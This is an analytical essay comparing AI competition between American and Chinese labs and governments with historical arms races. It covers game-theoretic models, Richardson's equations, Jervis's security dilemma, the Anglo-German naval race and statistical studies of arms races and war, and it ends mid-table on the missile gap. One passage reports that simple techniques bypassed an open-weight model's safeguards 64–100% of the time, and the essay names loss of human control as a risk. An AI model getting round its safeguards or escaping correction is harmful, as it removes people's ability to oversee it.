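# AI development as an arms race: the comparison with earlier races and the conditions for restraint

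## Who is competing in AI, and the basic ideas about rivalry

The AI race is the competition among companies and governments to build and use the most capable artificial intelligence. Politicians, executives and journalists often call it an arms race, usually meaning a contest between the United States and China. The label implies that each side will push ahead because the other does, and that neither will be able to slow down alone. The history and theory of arms races make it possible to check this prediction, but doing so first requires knowing who is racing, toward what, and in which sense of the word "race".

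### Two competitions

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) identifies two races, one among about five companies (perhaps only two, at most a dozen) and one between the two superpowers.

Three companies lead the American field: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes GPT; and Google, which makes Gemini. They are very close. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, combines many tests into a single score. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 169 and Google's best scored 166. On the same scale, OpenAI's GPT-5 and its successor GPT-5.5 are about eight points apart. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts the three American leaders with a changing group of dozens of Chinese companies,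 including DeepSeek; Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models; and Zhipu, which makes GLM and trades abroad as Z.ai.

The companies mainly want revenue. Ferguson writes of capital spending of up to $9 trillion over the next five years. A company spending on anything like that scale needs customers, who can leave when a rival's model is better. Some executives also give strategic reasons. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds Amodei's claim "more asserted than demonstrated" and asks how a marginal advantage in models would turn into military domination.

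Governments compete in AI for military power and economic weight, and nearly as much for prestige. The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 refers to a national strategy "to achieve global AI dominance". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" China's aims are less clear. Rendall and colleagues judge that it does not yet appear determined to race to the most extreme forms of AI, though it plainly takes pride in catching up. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in October by the state-run China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Each government also wants security from the other, which can keep a race going even when nobody wants to come first.

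The two competitions strengthen each other, because the contest between states gives companies an argument against regulation at home. Leading the Future, a political fund that OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz support, argues that AI rules would let China gain "global AI superiority". Ferguson reports that the fund raised more than $125 million in a year. In May 2026 Trump held back an order on voluntary government review of new models, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. He signed a weaker order in June.

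### What they are racing toward

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a frontier model in April may no longer be one by December.

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Rendall and colleagues require it to match the most competent people rather than the average person. They cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would outperform humans on nearly all tasks by 2047. They add that many people now expect AGI within a decade, and a few maintain that it has already arrived. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. It could follow AGI quickly if AI systems take over the work of improving AI, since each generation would help build a better one. Writers call this an intelligence explosion.

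Rendall and colleagues name three dangers in a race to AGI: a rival may pull ahead, the race may set off a war, or people may lose control of the AI. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. The first two dangers are familiar from earlier races. Loss of control is new, and the side that finishes first loses along with everyone else.

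### How far apart the rivals are

Most estimates of the gap between the United States and China are given in months, and most compare closed models with open-weight ones. The developer of a closed model keeps its weights (the numbers that training produces) private and sells access to the model. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. The best closed models are American and the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap between the two kinds of model is a rough measure of the gap between the countries.

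*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each major open-weight model's score with the date a publicly available closed model first matched it. On December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight field with a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, trailed by 177 days. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model, so Kimi's was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4. The comparison covers only public models, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

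The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Jaeho Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) found that the top open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, scored at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart report scores of 160 for GLM-5.3, 157 for an OpenAI model from March, 162 for one from April, and 171 for the October leaders, but warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

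Other estimates of the gap vary. Epoch AI's general index showed an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2025 estimate of about three months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the gap in cyber skills at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Estimates can differ widely even for a single model. A commenter in the forum thread *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026) pointed out that Kimi K3.1 Pro was six months behind on Epoch's general index at its release, about three times Raschka's figure.

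The choice of tests probably explains part of this. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones, which developers can see and prepare for. Taking all the estimates together, three to eight months is a fair range for late 2026, though the low end may well understate how far behind the followers are.

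A six-month lead means the follower can do now what the leader could do six months ago. How much that matters depends on what the leader's models became able to do in between. By Raschka's general measure, Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind at launch, but it was well behind the most cyber-capable American models in tests of hacking ability. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared them on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the American models reached step 28.5. In tests on 41 real software flaws, the American models hijacked the target in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did.

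A lead of some months also gives people time to prepare. Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after the announcement, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that this head start was over. They reported that GLM-5.3 had similar abilities, that anyone could download it, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, the developer of GLM-5.3, but Epoch's scores also place GLM-5.3 just below Mythos Preview.

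None of these figures measures national power. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that America's real edge is its AI computing power, about nine times China's, which allows more experiments, more AI researchers and more AI workers in the economy or, if needed, the military. Parrack's subject is *pacing*, which means deliberately slowing frontier development so that safety work can keep up. For that purpose, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, prefer to ask how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down. Some Chinese capability is homegrown, and some derives from American work, for instance through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The more China depends on American work, the less it gains when the United States slows down.

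### Arms races and other races

In a 1958 essay, Samuel Huntington defined an arms race as a progressive, competitive increase in armaments in peacetime by two states or coalitions, arising from "conflicting purposes or mutual fears". Colin Gray's 1971 definition allows for more than two parties, who see one another as adversaries, rapidly increase or improve their weapons, and shape their forces according to what the others have done and may do next. Both definitions describe a competitive build-up of military power in which each rival's effort responds to the other's. A state that would have bought the same weapons if its rival had not existed is therefore not in an arms race, even though it is arming.

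A technology race is a contest to reach a capability first, whether or not that capability is a weapon. It can have a finish line, as the race to put a person on the Moon did in 1969. An arms race has no finish line, because what matters is how the rivals' arsenals compare, and that can change every year. When a race has a finish line and second place is worth little, a competitor who is close to it has a strong reason to speed up. Some people believe AI has a finish line, because the first state to reach superintelligence would gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. If they are wrong, being some months ahead would not give a state that dominance.

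In a race to the bottom, each rival lowers a standard so as not to fall behind. With AI the standard is safety, and a company that spends an extra month on testing gives its competitors a month to gain on it. This can happen without hostility between the rivals. Researchers have used formal models of developers who trade safety for speed to work out when it happens. The same competition can be an arms race, a technology race and a race to the bottom at once.

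Fear alone can drive an arms race, through what the political scientist John Herz named the *security dilemma* in 1950. What one state does to protect itself makes another less secure, so the other arms too, and both end up poorer and no safer. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage over defence and when nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. AI seems to meet the second condition, because a model that finds 10,000 flaws for defenders to repair can also find them for attackers, and officials in Beijing have little means of knowing which use Washington intends. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may reach quite different views of who is ahead.

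### Four games

Game theory can show exactly when rivals will get stuck in a race. Suppose A and B each choose between restraint and racing without knowing the other's choice. The numbers in the tables below show how much each side values an outcome, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's number first. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of choices in which neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. Bold type marks the equilibria.

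**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | **2, 2** |

If B restrains itself, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraint. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by restraint. A therefore races either way, and so does B by the same reasoning. Each gets 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both showed restraint. Reassurance doesn't help, since A would race even if it were certain of B's restraint. A treaty helps only if it changes the payoffs. Suppose it imposes a penalty worth 2 on whoever races. Racing then yields 2 against a restrained rival and 0 against a racing one, so restraint is better in both cases. If cheats are caught only with probability *q*, the expected penalty is 2*q*. This must exceed the 1 point gained by racing, so *q* must be above one half. This is why *verification*, the means by which each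 party checks that the others keep an agreement, is such a large part of arms control.

Restraint can also last if the rivals meet repeatedly. Suppose each will race forever once the other has cheated. A side that cheats then gains 1 point now but loses 1 point in every later round, so restraint can hold as long as both sides value the next round at least half as much as the present one. This fails if the race has a finish line, because the winner faces no later rounds.

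**Trust dilemma (also called the stag hunt)**

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | **4, 4** | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | **2, 2** |

The only change is that each side now prefers mutual restraint to racing alone. This makes mutual restraint a second equilibrium, and A's choice depends on what it expects B to do. Let *p* be A's estimate of the chance that B restrains. Restraint is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so A does better to restrain when *p* is above one half. Reassurance works here, and so does a treaty without penalties, because neither side wants to break it while it expects the other to keep it. But the more A stands to lose by restraining alone, the more it has to trust B. If A thinks that a rival's superintelligence would mean subjugation, it might value lone restraint at −5 instead of 1, and then *p* has to exceed seven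 eighths.

**Chicken**

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | **2, 4** |
| A races | **4, 2** | 1, 1 |

Here mutual racing is the worst outcome for both sides, as it would be if racing led to war. In each equilibrium one side races and the other yields, and each side wants the other to yield. Both therefore have a motive to look reckless, but if both bluff for too long, they both race and receive a payoff of 1 each. A side that convincingly promises restraint gives its rival a reason to race. A treaty can settle which side yields on which issue, but it needs penalties to hold both sides to restraint, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

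**Deadlock**

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | **3, 3** |

Both sides race, and both prefer that to mutual restraint. Neither would sign a treaty in good faith, and reassurance would not help, because they are not racing out of fear. No diplomatic tool helps until at least one side changes what it wants, for example because it concludes that racing is more dangerous than it had thought.

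The two rivals may rank the outcomes differently. If A has the preferences of deadlock and B those of the trust dilemma, A races whatever B does and B races in response, though B would have preferred that both stop. To an outside observer, this looks the same as deadlock. Mutual racing is an equilibrium in three of the four tables, and in chicken it can still result from a failed bluff, so an observer cannot tell which game two rivals are in just from seeing them race. The game depends on how each rival ranks the outcomes, and with AI that ranking depends largely on how likely each thinks loss of control is.

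## How arms races grow and whether they lead to war

Governments choose between restraint and racing with every budget, not just once as in a two-by-two game, and each choice depends partly on what the rival has just bought. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, wanted to describe the causes of war mathematically, and he began writing equations for this process while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War.

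### Richardson's equations

Richardson's model follows two countries, A and B, whose levels of arms at time *t* are *x* and *y*:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand sides are the speeds at which the two arsenals grow. A's speed has three parts:

- Reaction, *ky*. The more arms B has, the faster A adds its own. The constant *k* measures how strongly A reacts.
- Cost, −*ax*. The more arms A already has, the harder it finds paying for others. Richardson called this fatigue.
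- Grievance, *g*. This is what A would add even if neither side had any arms, out of ambition or resentment. It is negative if A is content.

B's equation works the same way, with *l*, *b* and *h*.

Whether the arsenals level off depends on how reaction compares with cost. Suppose B adds one unit of arms and keeps it. A then adds *k/a* units, the point at which the extra cost cancels the extra reaction. B responds to each of those with *l/b* units, so its original unit leads it to add *kl/ab* more. If *kl/ab* is below 1, meaning *ab* is greater than *kl*, each round is smaller than the one before and the arsenals settle. Above 1, each round is larger.

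The full derivation starts from the balance point, where neither arsenal is changing. Setting both speeds to zero and solving gives

x₀ = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl) and y₀ = (lg + ah)/(ab − kl).

Let *X* and *Y* be the distances of *x* and *y* from this point. The grievances cancel out, which leaves dX/dt = kY − aX and dY/dt = lX − bY. Eliminating *Y* gives d²X/dt² + (a + b)dX/dt + (ab − kl)X = 0. Its solutions grow or shrink as e^(λt), where λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab − kl) = 0. The two values of λ are always real, with sum −(a + b) and product ab − kl. If *ab* exceeds *kl*, both are negative and any distance from the balance point shrinks toward zero. If *ab* is less than *kl*, one of them is positive and the distance grows exponentially.

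In an example with two identical countries, k = l = 1, g = h = 1, and both start with no arms. If arms are expensive, with a = b = 2, then *ab* is 4, *kl* is 1, and both countries settle at x = y = 1. If arms are cheap, with a = b = 0.5, then *ab* is only 0.25, less than *kl*, and the arsenals grow without limit. The formula then gives a balance point of −2, which is impossible because an arsenal can't be negative.

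| Time | Arms of each country, a = b = 2 | Arms of each country, a = b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 1.30 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 22.4 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 295 |

Grievance moves the balance point but does not affect whether the race is stable. Two contented countries, neither wanting anything from the other, can therefore still end up racing. With a = b = 0.5 and g = h = −1, the balance point is at 2. If both countries start at 1 they disarm, but if both start at 3 they race. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of university lecture notes, quotes Richardson's view that much of what people blame as aggressive intentions "is really only defensiveness". Conversely, if both countries scrapped all their arms while *g* and *h* stayed positive, both would begin rearming at once.

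Richardson tested the model on the years before 1914. He added up the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913, and plotted each year's increase against the total. The points fell almost exactly on a straight line. For every £1 million by which the total exceeded £195 million, it grew by another £0.73 million a year, as the model predicts for an unstable race. He had only four points, though. Smith (2020) notes in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* that exponential growth can equally come from pressures inside each country, such as a powerful arms industry, or from both countries responding to a third.

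The model also leaves out planning and bargaining. Richardson himself called the equations a description of what people would do "if they did not stop to think". The equations do not represent new kinds of weapons that make old ones obsolete, and their constants stay the same even when a government falls or a treaty comes into force. Adding a third country can upset the result, because three countries may be unstable together even when each pair is stable. The model also does not include the decision to go to war, so arms that grow forever might as easily end in bankruptcy.

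Later researchers had limited success fitting the equations to military budgets. According to Smith, India and Pakistan between 1962 and 1997 offered better evidence than most of a steady pattern of action and reaction, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers. The equations are most useful for suggesting questions about a race: how strongly each side reacts, what holds it back, and what it would want if it had no rival.

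### When one side's security threatens the other

Richardson took the strength of the reaction, *k*, as given. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explained why it should be high in some periods and low in others. Much of his answer is that *k* is higher when attack has the advantage and when the purpose of arms is unclear, the two conditions that worsen the security dilemma.

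Attack has the advantage when destroying an enemy's army and taking its land is easier than protecting one's own. Jervis separates two effects of the balance between attack and defence. The first is on spending. If a dollar of defence cancels more than a dollar of attack, a country can answer its rival's build-up with a smaller one, the rival can answer that with a smaller one still, and the race settles. This explains why a race might meet Richardson's stability condition. The second effect is on the risk of war in a crisis. If striking first brings a large advantage, a crisis can turn into a war that neither side wanted, because each fears that the other is about to attack. *Crisis stability* is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first, and it can be absent even when a race is slow and cheap.

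The distinction between offensive and defensive arms matters because a country that can buy purely defensive ones can protect itself without alarming anyone, and gets a warning when a neighbour starts to buy offensive ones. Fortresses are almost purely defensive because they cannot cross a border. Most weapons are harder to classify. Egypt needed anti-aircraft missiles, which look defensive, to cover the battlefield when it attacked Israel in 1973. Jervis found navies especially hard to classify.

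Combining the two conditions gives four worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive arms look alike | Doubly dangerous. Countries that only want safety buy the same arms as aggressors and have reason to strike first. | A security dilemma exists, but a mild one. Each side can be fairly safe without frightening the other much. |
| Offensive and defensive arms look different | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible. Peaceful countries can show what they are, and others get warning of an attack. | Doubly stable. Peaceful countries have no reason to buy offensive arms, and aggressors give themselves away. |

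Jervis thought that most of history belongs in the top right of the table, because attacking is usually harder than defending. Europe before 1914 came closest to the top left, largely because Prussia's quick victories in the 1860s and 1870s had wrongly persuaded governments that the next war would also be short and that the attacker would win. They armed heavily, reacted sharply to one another's increases and planned to move first, which is why, Jervis remarks, Richardson's theory fits these years well. But trenches and machine guns had given defence an enormous advantage. Jervis argues that if leaders had known this, they would have sent their soldiers to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. So a race depends on what governments believe about attack and defence, and those beliefs can be badly wrong for decades.

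Nuclear weapons complicate the scheme. No country can block a large nuclear attack, but attacking makes no sense if the victim can still retaliate and destroy the attacker. Jervis treats this as equivalent to an advantage for defence. He used the example of missile submarines, whose missiles in the 1970s could destroy cities in revenge but were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets. The submarines were also of little use for hunting other submarines. One side could build as many as it liked and the other would have no military need to respond, so *k* in Richardson's notation would be close to zero. Jervis acknowledged that governments may still want to match a rival's numbers to avoid looking weak, and that extra missiles may matter in a limited nuclear war.

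### Spirals and deterrence

All this assumes that both sides mainly want safety. Sometimes one of them does not, and then reassurance may invite the attack it was meant to prevent. In a 1976 book, Jervis set out two opposing accounts of how conflicts get worse. *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a handout from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, summarises both.

In the spiral model, country A threatens or arms against country B, expecting B to back down. B is frightened or offended and becomes more aggressive. A concludes that it was too gentle and does more of the same, until two countries with small differences are close to war. The remedy is conciliation. In the deterrence model, A makes concessions, expecting them to satisfy B. B concludes that its threats worked and demands more. When A finally stands firm, B does not believe it, goes too far and sets off a war.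 The remedy is to stand firm from the start.

Conciliation suits rivals who both prefer mutual restraint to racing alone, as in the trust dilemma, but a rival that would rather race alone will take advantage of it. Governments therefore need to know which kind of rival they face.

Some evidence can help show whether a rival is arming out of fear or ambition. The most direct is how it responds to restraint. Suppose A gives something up by holding back, but not so much that it would be fatal if B took advantage. A frightened B then has a reason to hold back too, while an ambitious B will take the gain and ask for more. What a rival buys is also evidence. In January 1939, when Mussolini assured Neville Chamberlain that Hitler's arms programme was defensive, Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, and asked what it wanted more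 arms for. Timing helps too, since a country that keeps arming after its rival has stopped is not merely reacting. Private records are better evidence than any of these, but they usually become available decades too late.

None of this is conclusive. Jervis warns that countries underestimate how threatening they look, so they readily mistake a rival's fear for ambition. The MIT handout adds the case of an aggressor that sincerely believes it is the victim. Firmness may provoke such a country because it does not think it has done anything wrong. A spiral can also occur without any mistake. In *Three Types of Spirals*, Stephen Van Evera points out that a state in the security dilemma may know that its defensive measures threaten others and take them anyway.

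Even the Cold War, which many people would give as the standard example of a spiral, is a disputed case. The historian Francis Gavin, in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, recalls being astonished to realise that Jervis himself had concluded that the security dilemma did not cause the Cold War.

The political scientist Charles Glaser argued in a 2004 article that an arms race may be a state's best choice, and that arming should be judged against the alternatives. On his account, a build-up makes sense when the rival is probably greedy, when attack has the advantage so that falling behind would be dangerous, or when the state cannot protect its ability to retaliate in any other way. The state has to weigh these gains against the fear it will cause, because a less secure rival may become more dangerous. Glaser faults states that arm more than their situation calls for or buy the wrong kind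 of arms, often because of domestic politics or bad strategic ideas. If a state arms wisely and war comes anyway, he argues, the arming did not make things worse, because restraint would have been riskier.

### The Anglo-German naval race

The naval race between Britain and Germany shows most of these forces. In 1898 Germany had a small fleet and Britain had the largest in the world. British policy was to keep as many battleships as the next two navies combined. That year Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the naval office in Berlin, persuaded the German parliament to pass a law providing for 19 battleships. A second law in 1900 doubled the number to 38.

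Tirpitz did not expect to match Britain's fleet. He reasoned that a strong enough German fleet, even in defeat, could do so much damage that Britain would be exposed to other navies. He called this the risk theory, and he expected the risk to make Britain avoid a war with Germany and treat it with more respect in disputes over colonies and trade. He wanted the ship numbers written into law to show that Germany would not give up halfway.

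Britain responded by making an alliance with Japan in 1902 and settling its colonial quarrels with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907. These agreements removed the threat from other navies, on which the risk theory depended. Britain also brought battleships home from distant stations. Tirpitz made the kind of error that the MIT handout lists among the causes of spirals. Governments expect others to give way to a threat, but the others band together against it.

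In 1906 Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, which carried ten 12-inch guns where earlier battleships usually had four, and whose steam turbines made it faster than any of them. Every older battleship suddenly lost much of its value. Britain had far more of them than any other country, so it lost the most, and Germany could now compete from a much more equal start. Britain's admirals went ahead because they expected other navies to build such ships anyway and wanted to be first. Richardson's equations cannot represent this event, since his *x* and *y* can rise or fall but cannot start again from zero.

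Germany laid down its first dreadnoughts in 1907, and a law of 1908 raised its building rate to four large ships a year. British ministers then heard reports that Germany was secretly ordering materials early and might have as many dreadnoughts as Britain by 1912. The navy asked for six new ships, and ministers who wanted to save money offered four. After a public campaign with the slogan "We want eight, and we won't wait", the government ordered eight. The German ships arrived much more slowly than the Admiralty had feared.

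Britain and Germany each had a reasonable case. Jervis quotes Sir Edward Grey, the British Foreign Secretary, who argued that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas for Britain "no naval victory could bring us any nearer to Berlin". Jervis calls the British position half correct. The German fleet was a weapon against Britain, but the fleet that protected Britain could also seize German colonies and cut off German trade in any quarrel, whether or not Britain intended to.

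The main attempt to stop the race came in February 1912, when Lord Haldane, the British war minister, went to Berlin. Britain wanted Germany to drop or slow a planned expansion of its fleet. In return, Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality if Germany became involved in a war on the Continent. Britain would promise only not to join an unprovoked attack on Germany, because a pledge of neutrality might have left France to face Germany alone. The talks failed, and Germany passed its new naval law, which added three battleships. Winston Churchill, by then in charge of the British navy, announced that Britain would keep 60 percent more dreadnoughts than Germany. He also said it would lay down two ships for every one Germany added to its existing programme, in effect stating Britain's value of *k*.

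Germany was already falling behind in the naval race. Its central government had trouble raising direct taxes, whereas Britain's budget of 1909 had taxed the rich more heavily to pay for pensions and battleships. Germany also faced strong armies on two borders. As Russia recovered from its defeat by Japan in 1905, German generals demanded money for soldiers, and a law of 1913 enlarged the army by more than 100,000 men. Germany went from building four large ships a year to two or three. Early in 1913 Tirpitz told a parliamentary committee that he could accept a ratio of 16 British battleships to 10 German ones, although the two governments never signed an agreement. (The Washington Naval Treaty later set binding ratios.) When war came in August 1914, Britain had 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers and Germany had 17.

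Richardson's terms describe the outcome well enough, since cost ended the race and the side with the heavier burden stopped first. The spiral model and the deterrence model each fit only part of the story. British fears in 1909 were exaggerated, as the spiral model would predict, but Tirpitz wanted more than safety, and British restraint alone would probably not have satisfied him. By Glaser's test the German programme was a mistake, because it was very expensive and left Germany with more enemies and fewer soldiers than it might otherwise have had.

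The naval race's part in causing the First World War is less clear. The race had eased by 1914, and the war began with a crisis in the Balkans and the mobilisation of armies. Jervis notes that both sides expected a great advantage from moving their armies first and none from moving their fleets first, so each navy prepared to defend itself. The naval race does much more to help explain why Britain joined the war against Germany than why the war began.

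### Counting wars

Grey wrote after the First World War that great armaments lead inevitably to war. History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* counters with the 1930s, when Britain, France and the United States failed to outgun Germany, Italy and Japan, and war came anyway. Individual cases can support either view, so from the late 1970s political scientists tried counting how often arms races ended in war.

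Michael Wallace published the first influential count in 1979. He took 99 serious disputes between major powers and checked whether both sides had been arming rapidly beforehand. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 became wars (82 percent), compared with 3 of the other 71 (4 percent). Differences this large are rare in the study of war. The figures appeared during an American debate about a nuclear arms treaty with the Soviet Union.

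Critics soon pointed out that Wallace had measured races by multiplying the two countries' rates of military growth, and the product can be high when only one country is arming (20 times 1 equals 4 times 5). He had also split the world wars into many pairs of countries, so those two wars supplied most of his cases of war. Paul Diehl could not reproduce the results. In 1983 he recounted with a different measure and fewer duplicates. In one of his tabulations, 3 of the 13 disputes that followed a mutual build-up led to war (23 percent), compared with 9 of the 73 other disputes (12 percent). With so few cases, the difference could easily be chance. Diehl's figures did not support the opposite theory either, that preparing for war keeps the peace.

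In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997), Susan Sample tested the rival measures of arms races on the rival lists of disputes. She found a positive link with every combination, and removing the disputed pairs from the world wars made little difference. In one version, which used Diehl's own measure, 14 of the 53 disputes that followed a race became wars (26 percent), compared with 17 of the 204 that did not (8 percent). If races and wars were unrelated, about 6 of the 31 wars would have followed a race, and a gap as large as the one she found would arise by chance about 3 times in 10,000. Her results support Wallace's claim that disputes are more likely to become wars after a race, but show that he greatly overstated the effect. In her figures, nearly three quarters of the disputes that followed a race ended without war, and more than half of the wars came without a race.

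All of these counts were flawed because they began with disputes, and a dispute is already a failure of deterrence. Suppose 100 pairs of rivals race, 90 become so cautious that they never confront each other, and 3 of the remaining 10 go to war. Anyone who starts from the disputes will see 3 wars in 10 and miss the 90 pairs that were deterred. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison avoided this problem in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (2005) by identifying arms races among long-term rivals from 1816 to 1993 whether or not a dispute followed. They found that races made both disputes and wars more likely, and found no sign that races deterred either. This is the best evidence that arms races are dangerous, because the study did not exclude races that stayed peaceful.

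By contrast, the more recent *Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025) followed 161 countries over 75 years and found that higher military spending did not make conflict more likely in the next few years. A 12 percent rise in spending went with a 2 percent lower chance of conflict ten years later, relative to the average. This small effect came mainly from civil wars, which are far more common than wars between states. The study found no significant effect when it looked at pairs of countries and counted only direct fighting between the two. It also measures spending whether or not a rival responds, so it covers many build-ups that were not races. It weakens the claim that military build-ups in general lead to war, but does little to challenge the earlier finding about rivals.

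### Cause or symptom

A correlation between arms races and wars does not establish that the races cause the wars. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, called for tests to determine whether the relationship is direct, indirect or spurious. It would be direct if the race itself made leaders fight, for example because one side expected to fall behind and attacked while it still could. It would be indirect if the race led to war through something else, such as mistrust that ruined later negotiations. It would be spurious if hostility produced both the arms and the war. Two countries that claim the same province, for example, are likely to arm against each other and to fight, and they might fight just as often without the arms race.

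Governments that expect a war buy weapons for it, so a buildup can precede a war without causing it. Germany enlarged its army in 1913 partly because its generals expected to fight Russia and France. Benmelech and Monteiro point out that this bias makes military spending look more dangerous than it is. They still found no rise in conflict, and this result is harder to dismiss because the bias would tend to make a rise appear.

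Gibler and colleagues partly avoided this difficulty by comparing only rivals, which are all hostile to begin with. They also used a statistical model that separates what leads to a dispute from what turns a dispute into a war, and they still found a link between arms races and war. But some rivals are more hostile than others, hostility is hard to measure, and nobody can run an experiment that gives two equally hostile pairs of countries different arsenals. The evidence supports treating an arms race between rivals as a warning, and probably as an added danger, though a smaller one than Grey believed.

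What a treaty can achieve depends on whether the arms themselves make war more likely. If they do, limiting them makes both sides safer even if they still dislike each other. If arms are mostly a symptom of a quarrel, limiting them saves money but doesn't resolve it, and in Richardson's equations a positive grievance term *g* on each side is enough to start the arming again.

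## How AI competition resembles and differs from earlier races

In Richardson's equations, each country knows how many arms the other has. In practice, governments usually have to guess, and their guesses are worst for new technology. In three technology races of the last century, the United States greatly overestimated its rival's progress.

### Three overestimated rivals

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The warning was reasonable. Chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom eight months earlier, Germany had some of the world's best physicists, and it had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had just seized. Germany did begin a weapons project that autumn. When the United States set up the Manhattan Project in 1942, many of its scientists thought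 Germany was ahead.

Germany had in effect just dropped out of the race for an atomic bomb. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) recounts that Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, and the project's physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers for other weapons. German research continued on a small scale, while the Manhattan Project grew to take up 0.4 percent of American GDP in 1944.

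A US Army mission code-named Alsos followed the front line across Europe in search of German physicists and their papers. In Strasbourg in November 1944, its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, read the files of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a leading member of the German nuclear project, and concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. The following April, the mission found the project's last experimental reactor in a cave at Haigerloch. The reactor had never sustained a chain reaction, which a team in Chicago had managed in December 1942.

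Work on the American bomb did not slow down, and the first test took place ten weeks after Germany surrendered. The physicist Joseph Rotblat had left the project at the end of 1944 because the reason for it no longer existed, but almost nobody followed. By Rotblat's later account, some colleagues wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and others thought the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan. Rotblat also recalled that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

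The Bulletin concludes that the scientists were right to start in 1942, given how little they knew, but that better intelligence would have made the rush unnecessary. It adds that the rush helped the next rival, the Soviet Union, whose spies could steal what the Americans had worked out.

The missile gap was a more complete mistake. In October 1957 the Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American spy planes could photograph only a small part of the Soviet Union, so intelligence agencies estimated how many intercontinental missiles Soviet factories could make, which was far more than they were making.

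| Date of the American estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 at some point between mid-1960 and mid-1962 |
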